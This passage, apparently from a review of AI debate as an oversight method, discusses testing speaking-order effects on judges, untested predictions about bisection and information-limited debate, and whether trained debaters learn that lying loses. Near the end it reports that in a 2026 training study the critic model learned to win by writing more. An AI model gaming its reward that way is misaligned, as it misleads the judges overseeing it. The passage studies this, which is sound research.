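To test Kovařík and Carey's rule about speaking order, researchers would have to check whether judges get the wrong answer on the questions where reversing the order changes the outcome most.

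Nobody has reported this test with real judges, although some have run similar ones. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared simultaneous debates with turn-based ones and found no significant difference in accuracy. They also ran new debates with the answers' positions swapped. Judges often favoured one position, more so in debates than in other formats, but average accuracy hardly changed.

Average accuracy can hide verdicts that depend on the order of the arguments. If reversing the order corrects ten verdicts and spoils ten others, accuracy stays the same, but nobody should trust those 20 verdicts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, AI judges read the same arguments in both orders, so the data could show which verdicts changed. The researchers reversed the order only to balance out position bias. Because the debaters didn't argue again, the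 reversal would test only the judge's habits.

### Predictions without a test

Nobody has directly tested the more precise predictions with real judges. No study has asked judges which possibilities they still consider open after each argument, so we don't know whether a person's set of possible worlds shrinks even roughly as the models describe. Testing the error limit for information-limited debate would require questions where researchers know how much each fact can change the answer. The quotations from hidden stories come closest to revealed features, but a quotation's meaning usually depends on the rest of the story.

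These experiments also didn't make debaters commit to a midpoint and continue with the disputed half, as bisection requires. The physics debates at OpenAI used similar rules, but the evidence from them is informal.

Most of the theory is about optimal play, but most experiments assign sides to models that have already been trained, so the debaters can't learn that lying loses. The 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues is the main exception here, but in its early runs the critic learned to win by writing more.
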